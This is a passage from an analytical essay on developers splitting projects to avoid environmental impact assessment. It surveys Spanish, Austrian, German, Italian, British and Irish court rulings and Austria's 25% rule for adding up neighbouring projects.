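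Judges also worried about combining too many projects. One regional court thought it would be disproportionate to treat all the wind farms in a province as one project. The Supreme Court later required a cumulative assessment of several wind farms but let each remain a separate project with its own EIA.

Judging by the short summaries, about nine of the 19 Spanish judgments rejected the division, nine accepted it, and the substation case mainly set out the test. Judges objected to the division in eight of the 12 wind farm cases but accepted it in all five transport cases, which concerned two motorways, a railway, a road and a port. The European court, by contrast, ruled against Spain on the coastal railway and the M-501 and gave Madrid's city council little support on the M-30. Spanish judges may have been readier to believe a public body's reasons for phasing, or more of the transport sections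 may have had their own EIAs, but five cases are too few to tell.

In a 2009 report that Ghirxi summarises, the European Commission had used a slightly different classification: slicing by territory, by developer, over time and through successive modifications. Slicing by developer means that closely connected owners apply separately. In the Maltese village of Qala, for example, different people filed four applications for what became a complex of 165 flats, and news reports linked all four to the same developer. A rule that adds up only one applicant's projects, as Ireland's forestry rule did, would miss this.

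### How common splitting is

Disputes over splitting recur in many sectors and at every level of the Spanish courts, but the cases do not establish Enríquez de Salamanca's view that splitting is more common than people admit. Nobody can work out a rate from disputed projects alone. Many splits are probably missing from the cases, since a dispute reaches court only if somebody notices the connection between the projects and can afford to sue. But the cases also include projects that judges found to be properly separate, which make up about half of the Spanish total.

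The number of lawsuits also depends heavily on local opposition. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that residents and environmental groups in Galicia, in north-western Spain, filed hundreds of suits that halted dozens of wind projects. The European court's August 2025 ruling in that dispute concerned the public's right to consultation, not splitting. The large number of suits is not evidence that Galician developers split their projects more often than others.

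Surveys of governments are not much more reliable. According to the Commission's 2009 report, most member states had recorded cases of splitting, involving pig and poultry farms, wind farms, housing, ski runs and roads, among others. Malta was not among them. By 2023 Ghirxi had found seven alleged Maltese cases, most of them housing, so Malta may have recorded none earlier only because nobody was looking for them. The allegations came mostly from news reports and campaigners, and in the two appeals whose results she gives, the tribunal did not require an EIA.

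Another approach is to look at project sizes. If developers respond to a limit, unusually many projects should fall just below it and unusually few just above. Textbooks list this clustering as a drawback of thresholds. *El efecto de la regulación sobre el tamaño de las plantas fotovoltaicas*, a study of Spanish solar plants by the economists Cuberes, Lacuesta and colleagues (2025), compares the number of plants at each capacity and finds a noticeable break between 40 and 50 megawatts that does not appear in other countries. The foreign comparison makes it less likely that 50 megawatts is simply a convenient size to build.

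However, Spain's 50-megawatt limit determines who approves a plant, not whether it needs an EIA. The central government handles larger plants and regional governments handle smaller ones. Based on a sample of projects approved in 2024, Cuberes and colleagues suggest that developers may stay below the limit because the central government takes longer and because some regions apply different criteria, though they do not consider the evidence conclusive. The preamble to Spain's 2013 environmental assessment law already cited a proposal to harmonise regional procedures, partly to avoid unjustified differences in environmental strictness between regions (BOE, 2013).

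Cuberes and colleagues also checked for splitting by adding together neighbouring plants with the same owner. Two adjacent 45-megawatt plants, for example, would count as one of 90, so the cluster below 50 megawatts should shrink if companies were splitting projects this way. The break was still visible, so splitting between adjacent plants with one owner cannot be the whole explanation. Some developers may have built smaller plants than they otherwise would, which is not splitting, and others may have split projects through separate companies or across more distant sites.

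The same ambiguity would affect a study of EIA thresholds. A cluster of pig farms just under the limit could be farms that kept fewer pigs to stay below it, or large farms that were split in two, and only the second group has avoided an EIA for a large project. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know who controlled each company, when each application arrived and which roads or cables the sites shared. The researcher would also need records of projects below the limit, but such records often do not exist, as the Irish peat cases showed. Even with all this information, someone would have to decide which sites formed one project, and judges disagree about how to do so.

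Comparing countries might help show how developers respond to thresholds. Austria's EIA threshold for hotels is almost double Germany's, according to work that Ghirxi cites, although both countries build hotels in similar Alpine terrain. If hotels clustered just below each country's limit, the limits would be the most likely cause. Researchers could make a similar comparison before and after a threshold changes. Either comparison would measure the response to the limit fairly well, but researchers would still have to trace owners and sites to tell splitting from ordinary downsizing.

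### Remedies before and during the EIA

Enríquez de Salamanca recommends several changes besides case-by-case examination and a specific prohibition on splitting, which Chile has adopted with penalties. One is to strengthen strategic environmental assessment, in which a government studies the effects of a whole plan or programme before anyone applies to build individual projects. This would have suited the M-30, because the city had a scheme for the entire road from the start. It is less useful for private wind farms unless the government first plans where they should go. The railway case shows another limit, since Spain could not rely on the assessment of a town plan for works that extended beyond the town.

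He also wants the authority that approves projects to play a larger role, and he would make scoping, the stage at which the authority decides what an EIA must cover, compulsory. An official could then insist that a wind farm's EIA include the power line. He also recommends barring developers from leaving out parts of a project later in the procedure. These measures deal well with splitting by component, but they do nothing about a project that has already avoided an EIA by staying below the threshold.

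Case-by-case examination addresses that problem, but Danish experience suggests that it gives developers another way to avoid assessment. In a 2005 study that Ghirxi describes, Nielsen and colleagues examined 98 Danish screenings, mostly of livestock farms, and interviewed developers and consultants. About 45% of the projects had changed before or during screening, for example in size, location or technology. The researchers regarded this as a success because developers were reducing the harm in advance.

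Bidstrup was more doubtful after surveying 121 practitioners in 2017. He found that informal talks about adjusting a project to avoid an EIA were common, and that whether they helped the environment depended on why people held them. A farmer can avoid an EIA by moving a barn away from a stream, which reduces the harm, or by leaving next year's barn out of the application, which only postpones it. An official who sees only this year's drawings may not be able to tell which the farmer has done.

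## Austria, Germany and Italy: adding neighbouring projects together

The Spanish railway and Madrid's ring road each had a public promoter that planned the whole project. More often, officials have to screen a gas well or a housing estate beside other developers' projects, or beside the same developer's earlier, already permitted works. Much of the CJEU's case law on these situations comes from Austrian disputes. Austria sets numerical thresholds for many kinds of project, and its provincial environment ombudsmen, who are public officials, can demand a formal decision on whether a project needs an EIA. Splitting is therefore more likely to be discovered there than in a country that relies on residents to notice it and pay for a lawsuit.

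### A power line across a border

Alpe Adria Energia, an Italian company, wanted to connect the Italian and Austrian grids with a 220-kilovolt overhead line. About 41 kilometres would run through Italy and 7.4 through Austria. Annex I of the EIA Directive requires an EIA for all lines of that voltage longer than 15 kilometres. In October 2007 the provincial government of Carinthia decided that the line needed no Austrian EIA because the Austrian part was too short.

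Carinthia's argument had some merit, because the Directive has a procedure for a project in one country that affects another but does not mention projects that two countries share. Carinthia concluded that each country should apply its own law to its own section. The environment ombudsman appealed, and the Austrian environmental tribunal referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

In *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten v Kärntner Landesregierung* (2009), the CJEU treated the line as one project of 48.4 kilometres and held that cross-border projects were not exempt just because the Directive did not mention them. Austria had to carry out an EIA for the part on its own territory. The Court repeated its rule against splitting, although the company had not divided the project and the route simply crossed a border. If Carinthia had been right, a 30-kilometre line with 15 kilometres in each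 of two countries would have needed no automatic EIA in either.

Nobody disputed that the line was a single project, since neither half of an interconnector is useful without the other. The later Austrian cases were harder because each part could work by itself.

### An airport that expanded twice

In July 2002 the operator of Salzburg airport applied to build another terminal, saying that it needed more room to check baggage. The terminal was built in 2003 and 2004 and then opened. In 2004 the operator applied to expand again, with warehouses, parking and aircraft stands on about 90,000 square metres to the south-west, and hangars and more parking on almost 120,000 square metres to the north-west. In March 2006 the province's environmental law office asked for an EIA covering both the terminal and the expansion.

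Austrian law required an EIA for changes to an airport only if they would probably add at least 20,000 aircraft movements a year, or about 55 a day. The works at Salzburg fell below this threshold. In *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013), the CJEU rejected the threshold for much the same reasons as it had rejected Ireland's size limits. Changes at small and medium-sized airports would never reach it, and it applied regardless of location, although Salzburg's airport is close to the city.

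The CJEU was more cautious about adding the terminal to the expansion. It said that counting cumulative effects "can be necessary" to stop developers from splitting projects, and left the Austrian court to examine whether, and how far, to assess the two together. The Austrian court had already indicated that it would do so, because it saw an objective and chronological link between them. The CJEU did not adopt that phrase as a test or say how far back a court should look for earlier projects. The terminal's effects could still help to show that the expansion needed an EIA, even though passengers were already using the terminal.

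The airport and the Austrian government also objected on grounds of legal certainty, arguing that the airport had relied on the published threshold and that a directive binds governments, not companies. The Court answered that the user of the land must bear the consequences when a state applies the Directive late. This is hard on a developer who obeyed national law, although the airport faced a possible study, not a fine. A developer who divides a project to fit under a national threshold therefore takes a risk even if each part falls below it, because the threshold itself may be unlawful.

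### One more gas well

In August 2011 the Austrian economy ministry allowed the company Rohöl-Aufsuchungs AG to drill an exploratory well up to 4,150 metres deep in the municipality of Straßwalchen without an EIA. If the company found gas, it could extract up to a million cubic metres as a trial, at 150,000 to 250,000 cubic metres a day. An EIA is automatically required for commercial gas extraction above 500,000 cubic metres a day, but Austria applied this threshold to each well separately. Three wells each producing 250,000 cubic metres a day would together exceed the threshold without triggering an automatic EIA.

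The municipality already had about 30 gas wells, and the ministry had counted none of them. The municipality and 59 other applicants sued. The Austrian court asked whether the authorities should have considered the cumulative effects of all projects of the same kind, meaning every drilling site in the municipality.

In *Marktgemeinde Straßwalchen and Others v Bundesminister für Wirtschaft, Familie und Jugend* (2015), the CJEU held that the threshold for automatic assessment did not cover exploratory drilling, because a company cannot know how much gas it will extract per day until it has drilled. The Court therefore did not decide whether Austria could apply the threshold to each well separately. But the well was a "deep drilling" under Annex II, so the authority had to screen it and consider its effects together with those of other projects.

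The Court then made the duty wider than the Austrian judges had suggested. It held that, "where nothing is specified", the other projects need not be of the same kind, and the authority cannot consider only those within the municipality. The authority must assess whether other projects could make the well's effects greater. For instance, a drilling rig's lorries have a greater effect on a road that already carries quarry traffic.

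The authority does not have to add up the 31 wells and may still decide that no EIA is necessary, as long as projects whose combined effects are likely to be significant do not all escape assessment. Reuters' *Shale gas drillers have to consider cumulative impact* reported that both the industry and environmental campaigners welcomed the ruling, probably because it left open whether an EIA was needed. The Austrian environment ministry said the Court had supported its position.

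### Giving reasons

An official can satisfy a duty to consider neighbouring projects with a single sentence saying that they do not matter. When Bulgarian officials screened several wind farm projects at Kaliakra, a protected area with important bird habitats, they merely stated in their decisions that they expected no cumulative effects.

The CJEU ruled against Bulgaria in *Commission v Bulgaria* (2016), a case brought by the European Commission. Kyriazopoulou (2016), in *ECJ Cases, part 2*, quotes the Court's finding that merely claiming there would be no cumulative effects did not prove that a detailed assessment had established this. Bulgaria had produced no evidence that one had. The Court also held that a flawed screening decision can breach the Directive even if the project never obtains all its permits, so a challenger does not have to wait until the turbines are built.

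Under the ruling, an official who believes that two wind farms will not affect the same birds must record in the file how they reached that view, even if they are right. This also helps against splitting. A developer who has divided a project will usually say little in either application about the other half, but an official has to find out what the neighbouring project is before explaining why it does not matter.

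### The hotel in Vienna

WertInvest planned to demolish the InterContinental Hotel in central Vienna and build several buildings with hotel rooms, offices, homes and conference space, and an underground skating rink. The land is within a UNESCO World Heritage Site. According to Courthouse News, the investor, Tojner, withdrew one application and filed another for a smaller scheme. When the city did not decide on the permit, the company went to court and argued that the project was too small to need an EIA.

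| | The scheme | Austrian threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross floor area | 89,000 m² | more than 150,000 m² | 59% |
| Land | 1.55 hectares | at least 15 hectares | 10% |

In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-575/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law does not allow Austria to make an EIA depend on these two figures alone. Land is scarce in a city, so most urban projects would fall far below 15 hectares, and the law ignored location even for a World Heritage Site. It left the Vienna court to check whether the thresholds exempted all or almost all urban projects. Austria had lost a case over Salzburg airport on similar grounds ten years earlier.

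WertInvest had not split its scheme, but the case shows how much the effect of an aggregation rule depends on the threshold. Nearly ten schemes of this size would have to stand side by side to reach the 15-hectare threshold, so adding neighbouring projects together would have made almost no difference in central Vienna.

The Court also dealt with splitting by stage. The authority may not grant permits for individual construction works that belong to a larger urban development while an EIA or a case-by-case screening is still under way. A developer therefore cannot get a permit for the underground car park first and have the towers considered only after it has been dug.

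### Austria's 25% rule

Austria also has a written rule for adding projects together. JUSLINE's *§ 3 UVP-G 2000 Gegenstand der Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfung* gives section 3 of the Austrian EIA Act in the version in force since 24 July 2025. Subsection 2 applies to a project on the Act's list that falls below its threshold. The authority works through the following steps:

1. It checks that the new project's capacity is at least 25% of the threshold. If not, the rule does not apply.
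2. It looks for other projects of the same kind that are spatially connected with the new one. They count if they already exist, have approval, or were the subject of an earlier complete application.
3. It adds their sizes to that of the new project. If the total does not reach the threshold, the procedure ends.
4. If the total does reach it, the authority examines whether the accumulated effects are likely to do significant harm. The new project needs an EIA, in a simplified form, only if they are.

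A developer who volunteers for an EIA does not have to go through the examination. The examination is a rough check, and the authority must decide within six weeks. Section 3a of the Act (also on JUSLINE) applies the same 25% minimum to changes to existing projects.

Suppose that the threshold for a housing scheme is 50 hectares, so that the minimum share is 12.5. One scheme of 22 hectares already stands beside the site, and another of 18 hectares has its permit. Together they cover 40 hectares. What happens next depends on how a third developer applies:

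| New application | Share of threshold | Total with neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hectares | 30% | 55 hectares | The authority examines the combined effects |
| 12 hectares | 24% | 52 hectares | No examination, because the share is below 25% |
| 9 hectares | 18% | 49 hectares | No examination, for the same reason |
| Two applications for 7.5 hectares each | 15% each | 47.5, then 55 hectares | No examination of either, if they are separate projects |

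If a fourth developer applies for 14 hectares a week after the 15-hectare application, the authority ignores the fourth scheme when it considers the third. When it considers the fourth, it adds all three earlier schemes, for a total of 69 hectares.

The rule has advantages over Ireland's old forestry rule. It has no look-back period, so a developer gains nothing by waiting, and it applies regardless of who owns the neighbouring projects. It also covers the 90 hectares of farmland from the first section fairly well. The first application for 45 hectares passes, but the second brings the total to 90 and triggers an examination. Pending applications count, so the developer cannot avoid the examination by filing the second before the authority has approved the first. Two applications filed on the same day are harder to deal with, because neither is earlier.

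The weakest point is the 25% minimum share. A developer could in theory divide a 60-hectare scheme into five parts of 12 hectares, each at 24% of the threshold. Austrian judges deal with this by asking whether the parts are really one project. In a ruling on the legal database gesetzefinden.at (2019), the Supreme Administrative Court distinguished a project that falls just short of the threshold from one that a developer splits into parts below 25% to avoid any examination. The authority can deal with the first kind by adding up neighbouring projects in the ordinary way. According to a further ruling (gesetzefinden.at, 2021), Austrian law defines a project broadly to stop developers from applying for only part of a project and building the rest earlier or later.

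Adding neighbouring projects together often makes it unnecessary to decide whether they are a single project. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2007) considered two developments on either side of a shared access road. It added their parking spaces together, found that the total exceeded the threshold, and saw no need to decide whether the developments were one project. It also accepted the finding that their joint effect on air quality would be significant. Counting parking spaces is much easier than deciding where one project ends, which is perhaps the strongest argument for a written rule.

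Projects can be added together only if they are measured in the same unit, however. The VwGH (2008) refused to combine a gas pipeline, a power line and a gas storage site because the Act set different kinds of threshold for them and gave no way to add them. The refusal makes sense arithmetically but is hard to reconcile with Straßwalchen, in which the CJEU said that a screening may have to consider other kinds of project. An authority could follow both rulings by adding up similar projects and then, for any project it screens, considering what dissimilar neighbours add to its effects. The Austrian subsection provides only for the sum, so a small pipeline beside a large gas store may never be screened.

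### Germany's closer connection

Germany defines cumulation more narrowly but gives it a stronger legal effect. Under section 10(4) of its EIA Act, projects cumulate when they are of the same kind and closely connected, whether one developer carries them out or several. Projects are closely connected if the areas they affect overlap and they relate to each other functionally and economically. Technical installations must also share operational or structural facilities. Bundesumweltministerium (2025), the federal environment ministry's guidance on the Act, discusses each condition. If cumulating projects together reach the size threshold for a mandatory EIA, they need one without a prior examination of their effects.

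If two unrelated families own pig farms 300 metres apart, with separate slurry tanks but overlapping smells and ammonia, the Austrian authority could add the animals together, although it might then decide that the effects were minor. In Germany the farms would not be added together, because the businesses are unconnected. If a single company ran both, the economic link might exist, but the company could still argue that the sites shared no facilities. The Spanish tests based on cables and access roads have the same weakness.

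The Bundesumweltministerium's *UVP-Anpassungsgesetz* (2026), a draft bill dated 27 July 2026, would remove that condition by deleting the third sentence of section 10(4), on shared facilities. The ministry describes the change as essential for complying with EU law and cites a CJEU order of February 2023 on cumulating projects. The company with two pig farms could no longer rely on its argument about the slurry tank, but the unrelated families would still fall outside the definition. The draft would also exempt several kinds of change to existing farms and wind turbines from assessment, such as rebuilding a barn to improve animal welfare without adding animals.

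German law used to be narrower still. An older guide by the same ministry, then abbreviated BMUV, listed as one condition for cumulation that the projects be simultaneous, so a developer could in principle avoid the rule by building one part after the other. The 2025 guidance has a separate heading for cumulation that arises later.

In a recent German dispute, the developer split the decision as well as the works. German law lets wind developers ask for a preliminary decision on particular questions, such as noise, before they apply for the full permit. One developer obtained such a decision for four of 20 planned turbines, and the local municipality sued. Under the statute, the authority did not have to make a preliminary assessment of the whole project at that stage.

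*Case law update I/2026* (2026), by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, summarises a judgment of 16 April 2026 by the Higher Administrative Court in Münster. The court found that the 20 turbines were cumulating projects under section 10(4) and needed an EIA. The statutory shortcut did not remove this requirement for the questions that the preliminary decision settled for good, in this case noise and shadows. The court also found the authority's later screening inadequate. The authority had treated effects as significant only if they were unlawful, but the court considered an EIA necessary as soon as they came near the legal limits.

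The court declared the preliminary decision unlawful and unenforceable rather than annulling it, and the authority can repair the fault in supplementary proceedings. That seems sensible for a wind farm at the planning stage, since the developer keeps its place in the procedure and the public still gets an assessment before the decision takes effect. The judgment also left developers some freedom to proceed in stages, because the EIA at this point only has to cover the effects that the preliminary decision settles.

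Not every challenge to the German rules has succeeded. Bavaria's higher administrative court (VGH München) rejected an environmental association's claim that the EIA thresholds for wind power breached EU law. The case, *Verbandsklage gegen die Genehmigung zur Errichtung und zum Betrieb von zwei Windenergieanlagen* (2026), concerned two turbines.

### Four permits in the Adriatic

On 27 August 2013 the Australian company Global Petroleum applied for four permits to search for oil and gas off the coast of Puglia, in southern Italy. The four areas adjoined one another, and each measured slightly less than 750 square kilometres, the most that Italian law allowed an exploration permit to cover. According to Lusi (2020), in *Italian Court Asks EU to Rule in Oil & Gas Permits Dispute*, local authorities accused the company of making four requests, covering almost 3,000 square kilometres in total,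 to get round the rules.

The four applications look like a clear case of splitting. The company filed them on the same day, for adjoining areas and with the same method, and each was just below the limit. The Puglia region argued that they were one exploration project and that the limit should apply to the company, not to each permit. A court in Rome disagreed, and Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU for guidance.

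The CJEU's *Regione Puglia* (2022) nevertheless allowed the arrangement, on two conditions. The 750-square-kilometre limit came from rules on awarding exploration rights, which fall under a 1994 EU directive mainly about competition. That directive does not limit how many permits a company may hold, and it allows for the holder of one area to be awarded the adjoining one. Italy could therefore let one company hold several adjoining permits if the combined area still made technical and economic sense for exploration and other companies had a fair chance to apply.

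Italy also had its own aggregation rule, which capped the total exploration area of a company and its corporate group at 10,000 square kilometres, enough for 13 permits of the maximum size. Because the cap covered parent companies and subsidiaries, Global Petroleum could not have exceeded it by applying through affiliates.

The ruling was stricter on environmental assessment. The company planned to survey the seabed with air guns, which release compressed air to send seismic waves into the rock and can harm marine life. The four permits could stay separate, but the CJEU held that the EIA had to cover the cumulative effect of the projects in the company's applications.

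The result is consistent with the earlier cases because the splitting had a different effect. In Ireland, parts below the limit got no assessment. Global Petroleum had applied for an EIA for each of its four surveys, so dividing the area did not let it avoid one. The remaining danger was that nobody would add up the four surveys' effects, which a joint assessment does. Stangl (2022), in *‘Salami Slicing’ of Exploration Projects is not contrary to the Hydrocarbons Directive*, found the outcome unsurprising because the 1994 directive leaves governments so much discretion, but suggested that Europe's climate targets might call for stricter licensing of fossil fuel projects.

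The ruling may have changed little for the company. The Debrecen Sun reported that the Italian authorities had already found the four surveys environmentally acceptable in 2016 and 2017, even taking their cumulative effect into account. Since the Bulgarian case, saying so is not enough, and the Italian judges would have to check whether the authorities had actually analysed that effect.

The Court did not decide whether the four surveys were one project. Pouikli and Tsakalogianni, who discuss the case alongside Greek practice, propose using criteria as rebuttable presumptions. If an application showed certain signs of splitting, the authority would presume that the developer had split the project unless the developer proved otherwise. Global Petroleum might then have had to explain the simultaneous filing and the shared boundaries. The presumption would help with the problem of proof on which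 the Irish regulator lost the Harte Peat case, although a company that phased its work for good reasons would also have to defend itself.

### The last developer to apply

All these rules burden the last developer to apply. In the housing example, the first two developers built or got permission for 40 hectares without an EIA. The third wants only 15 hectares, the smallest of the three schemes, but faces the examination and perhaps an EIA of effects that come mostly from other people's houses. The authority can no longer change the first two permits, so the third developer is also likely to have to provide any extra noise barriers or drainage ponds. The rule may also encourage developers to file early and leave the next applicant to cross the threshold, though Austria limits this by counting only complete applications.

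Part of the answer, following the reasoning in Straßwalchen, is that a new project can do more harm because of what is already there. If a stream can absorb the runoff from 40 hectares of roofs and roads but not from 55, the third scheme, which adds the last 15 hectares, causes the flood, and only its developer can still change the design. This reasoning works well for rivers, road junctions and air quality, where capacity is limited. It is less convincing for the loss of farmland, since 15 hectares of field are worth the same whether they disappear first or last.

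There is also no obvious way to put the burden on the first developer instead, because nobody could have described the third scheme when the first application arrived. Reopening old permits each time a neighbour applied would make it hard to borrow against them. The complaint of unfairness is much weaker where the same developer is responsible for both the earlier and the later works, as at Salzburg airport.

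The burden in Austria seems light. The 25% minimum exempts the smallest projects, the examination takes only weeks, and the developer must study the harm but need not compensate for what the neighbours did. None of Austria's 33 screenings in 2022 led to an EIA, which suggests that the objection is exaggerated, but also that the examinations may rarely have any effect.

The strategic assessments that Enríquez de Salamanca recommends would be fairer. The Italian government told the CJEU that it had suspended the award of all new exploration permits, including Global Petroleum's, until it approved a general plan for such activities. If a plan like this includes a proper environmental study, the public pays for most of the work on cumulative effects, and it matters much less which company files first.

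## Britain and Ireland: deciding whether two developments are one project

English councils have to decide whether two developments are really one project, a question Austrian officials can often avoid because they have a formula for adding up neighbouring projects. The usual starting point is a 1991 case that the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds brought against Swale council in Kent. The judge, Simon Brown, held that an authority should look beyond the proposal in front of it when that proposal is an "integral part of an inevitably more substantial development". He reasoned that the smaller development promotes the larger one and so brings the larger one's effects with it, and that developers could otherwise evade the rules by applying piece by piece. The word "inevitably" limits the test, because most developers hope to expand one day and a council cannot assess every possible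 expansion.

Simon Brown applied this idea to only one of the two checks in a screening decision. An English council first checks whether a proposal belongs to a listed category and exceeds any size limit for it, and then whether it is likely to have significant effects. He thought the council could consider the wider development when assessing effects, but should decide category and size strictly on the development in the application. This means that if the limit is half a hectare, a developer can apply for 0.4 hectares of a larger project, and the council never reaches the second check, where it could have considered the rest.

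### Four English cases

The Court of Appeal narrowed the gap in *Barbara Burridge v Breckland District Council* (2013). Greenshoots Energy wanted to make gas from biomass near the village of Kenninghall in Norfolk and burn it in a heat and power plant. It first proposed both on one site, and the council decided that they needed no EIA. The company then moved the proposed heat and power plant to a feed mill about 1.1 kilometres away, further from the village, and filed a separate application for the plant and an underground gas pipe between the sites. The council considered the second application too small to need screening and approved both applications on the same day.

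All three judges held that the two plants were one project and had to be counted together against the size limit. One plant could not sensibly operate without the other, and the committee had considered both at the same meeting, using reports that referred to each other. The distance between the plants made no difference because a pipe connected them. Nobody accused the company of manipulating the system.

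The neighbour who sued still lost, because two of the judges let the permissions stand after the council's planner testified that he had thought about the changes at the time and would again have concluded that no EIA was necessary. Pill, who dissented, distrusted evidence that the planner had produced only on the day of the first hearing. He also noted that the government had since ordered an EIA for two almost identical applications, which it had considered together with a related hatchery extension. His position seems stronger, since a ruling against splitting deters little if the council can repair the omission with a witness statement.

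*Burridge* covers linked applications that reach the planning committee together. Davis, a judge in the majority, acknowledged that a developer might instead file small applications one after another. He said this would be unacceptable if done deliberately to avoid the rules, but left the problem for another case.

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in Larkfleet v South Kesteven (2015). Lincolnshire's highway authority had permission for a relief road south of Grantham that would also serve a new suburb of about 3,700 homes. Larkfleet, which was a developer with interests on the other side of the town according to Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal considers scope of project for the purposes of environmental*, argued that the road and the homes were one project. The court disagreed because there was a freestanding public interest in a bypass to relieve the town's traffic,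 as Estates Gazette's *Developer fails in appeal attack on Grantham link road* reported. The road's EIA had also considered the combined effects of the road and the homes, although the housing application came several months after the road's permission, as Mills & Reeve's *Larkfleet challenge to Grantham link road fails in the Court of Appeal* explains.

Sales, who gave the judgment, accepted that assessing two projects' cumulative effects may produce less information than assessing them as one project. He warned councils to watch for developers who split a project to get a "foot in the door". But he thought that examining all related works before any could start would cause undue delay, and that a cumulative assessment gave enough protection when the projects were truly distinct.

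The High Court's *R(Wingfield) v Canterbury CC + Anr* (2019) produced the list of factors that judges now cite. A resident argued that 370 homes planned for a former colliery near Canterbury belonged to the same project as 250 homes on the farm next door. In 2013 the sites' previous owners had issued a joint brochure about regenerating the village. The cooperation ended by 2014, however, and both sites then changed hands. The new owners had no connection with each other, and each scheme had its own access and drainage. They applied within a month of each other, which the judge, Lang, thought was a coincidence. She listed four factors that may be relevant:

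- common ownership, where the same person owns or promotes both sites
- simultaneous decisions, where one committee considers both applications on the same day with cross-referenced reports
- functional interdependence, where one part could not function without the other
- ability to stand alone, where a development is justified on its own merits and would go ahead without the other.

The last factor counts against treating two developments as a single project, and Lang called it perhaps the most important in the case before her. She treated overlapping environmental effects as relevant but not decisive, since independent projects that are close together also have them. The European judges in the Madrid ring road case had a different emphasis, mentioning proximity, similarity and interaction. Two adjoining housing estates about 30 metres from the same nature reserve would have a fairly weak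 case for being separate projects on those criteria, but they easily count as separate on Lang's, which mostly concern who is building and why.

In the Court of Appeal's *The King (on the application of Ashchurch Rural Parish Council) v Tewksbury* (2023), nobody had yet applied for permission for the second development. Tewkesbury council wanted a bridge over the Bristol to Birmingham railway to open up land for a garden town of up to 10,195 homes. The government had offered about £8.1 million towards the bridge, but the council had to draw it down by March 2022, before the housing plans would be ready. In return, the council promised to use its best endeavours to build 826 homes. It applied for the bridge alone, without permanent roads at either end, and decided that the bridge by itself would have no significant effects and needed no EIA.

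The council's lawyer argued that there could be no salami slicing because nobody had yet defined the larger project. Andrews, who gave the judgment, replied that the council had confused what the project is with what effects it will have. Missing details about the homes make the effects harder to predict, but it is still clear that the bridge is for the homes. Nor were the effects unknowable, because the council's own consultants had already modelled the traffic from 826 homes "for information". The council had been trying to meet a funding deadline, and the Court accepted that it had not concealed its plans, but still quashed the permission and sent the application back.

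| | Burridge | Larkfleet | Wingfield | Ashchurch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Gas plant; heat and power plant | Relief road; new suburb | Two adjoining housing schemes | Railway bridge; first phase of a garden town |
| Same owner or promoter? | Yes | Same landowner, different developers | No | Council promoted the bridge and led the town plan |
| Decided together? | Yes, on the same day | No | No, over a year apart | No, no housing application yet |
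| Could the challenged part function alone? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would it go ahead alone? | No | Yes, as a bypass | Yes | No |
| Did it have an EIA? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outcome | One project, but permissions stood | Separate projects | Separate projects | Permission quashed, council to reconsider |

Function and the ability to stand alone are consistent with the result in all four cases, while ownership and timing are not. Simultaneous decisions are a particularly weak sign that two developments are one project. They helped the claimant in *Burridge*, but a developer can avoid them by filing the second application a year later. Lawrence's *When two become one* advises developers to consider the risk before submitting separate applications at around the same time. American courts rely mainly on a test close to the stand-alone factor, called independent utility. It is harder to manipulate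 than timing, but it requires predicting what the developer would otherwise have done, and the developer supplies most of the evidence.

The row on EIAs matches the results just as well, though it is not on Lang's list. Laws explained why in a 2012 English case about radioactive waste at a landfill site. He distinguished disputes over whether a project needs an EIA from disputes over how much an EIA should cover. He wrote that the courts had been "energetically concerned" to stop piecemeal applications in the first kind of dispute, but that this approach did not simply carry over to the second. A year later the High Court allowed the government to promote the two phases of HS2, a high-speed railway, in separate bills and to assess only the first phase in the first bill. English courts have therefore usually accepted a split when the developer carried out an EIA for each part.

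### Wind farms and their cables

Wind farms test that assumption. British and Irish developers, like some Spanish ones, commonly apply for the turbines first and leave the grid cable until the network operator has settled its route. The turbines still get an EIA, but it omits the cable, which everyone knows must follow. The remedy is to widen the EIA to cover the cable. Adding up the sizes of the parts would not help, because the project is already over the threshold.

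The omission can still do harm. An authority that approves turbines without knowing the cable's route cannot consider that route when it judges the site, and it will find the cable hard to refuse once the turbines are up. In a 1994 opinion for the European Court of Justice, Advocate General Gulmann wrote that if the owner of a proposed power station plans to enlarge it fourfold, for example, the EIA for the first part should consider the enlargement when it examines whether the site is suitable. The Court decided that case on another point, but British and Irish judges still rely on his reasoning. The risk is greatest when the later part may be exempt from planning permission, because it may then never have an EIA of its own.

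*Raeshaw Farms Ltd v Scottish Ministers* (2026), a Court of Session decision that reviews the cases, explains that Irish judges treat the matter as one of principle. In Ó Grianna (2014), the High Court in Dublin considered six turbines that had permission without a grid connection. Peart held that the turbines and the connection were one project, since the turbines served no function without it. He took the lack of a cable design as a sign that the developer had applied too early. In a 2017 case, another developer claimed that its cable, which would run through three counties, needed no planning permission. Baker held that a developer may apply for the parts separately but cannot treat the cable as exempt, because an EIA has to cover the whole project. Quinn added in 2023 that screening the cable, however thoroughly, is no substitute for that assessment.

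The Irish rule has limits. In a 2022 case before Ireland's Supreme Court, both sides accepted that dairy farming was not part of a cheese factory project, even though the factory could not run without milk.

A developer that breaks the rule does not always lose its permission. The Westmeath Examiner's *Coole wind farm plan quashed over EIA notice failures* reported on a 13-turbine scheme whose public notices had not mentioned a 26-kilometre underground cable. Quinn held in June 2025 that the planning board therefore had no jurisdiction to grant permission. The newspaper took the permission to be quashed, but the form of the order was still in dispute. Quinn ruled on it that November in the High Court of Ireland's *North Westmeath Turbine Action Group & Anor v an Bord Pleanála* (2025), and according to Casemine's *When a fundamental EIA public‑notice breach does not trigger certiorari*, he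 did not quash the permission. Much like the neighbour in *Burridge*, the objectors won their legal argument but did not stop the development.

Scottish judges had been more flexible. In 2008 one allowed a developer on Skye to assess a wind farm separately from the pits that would supply its stone, because earlier studies had found no significant effects from the pits, either alone or with the turbines. In 2021 another let the promoters of a spaceport in Sutherland leave out the visitor facilities, because nobody yet knew how large the safety zone around the launch pad would be or where visitors could safely stand. The facilities would also need their own planning permission, and the authority would have to assess the combined effects then.

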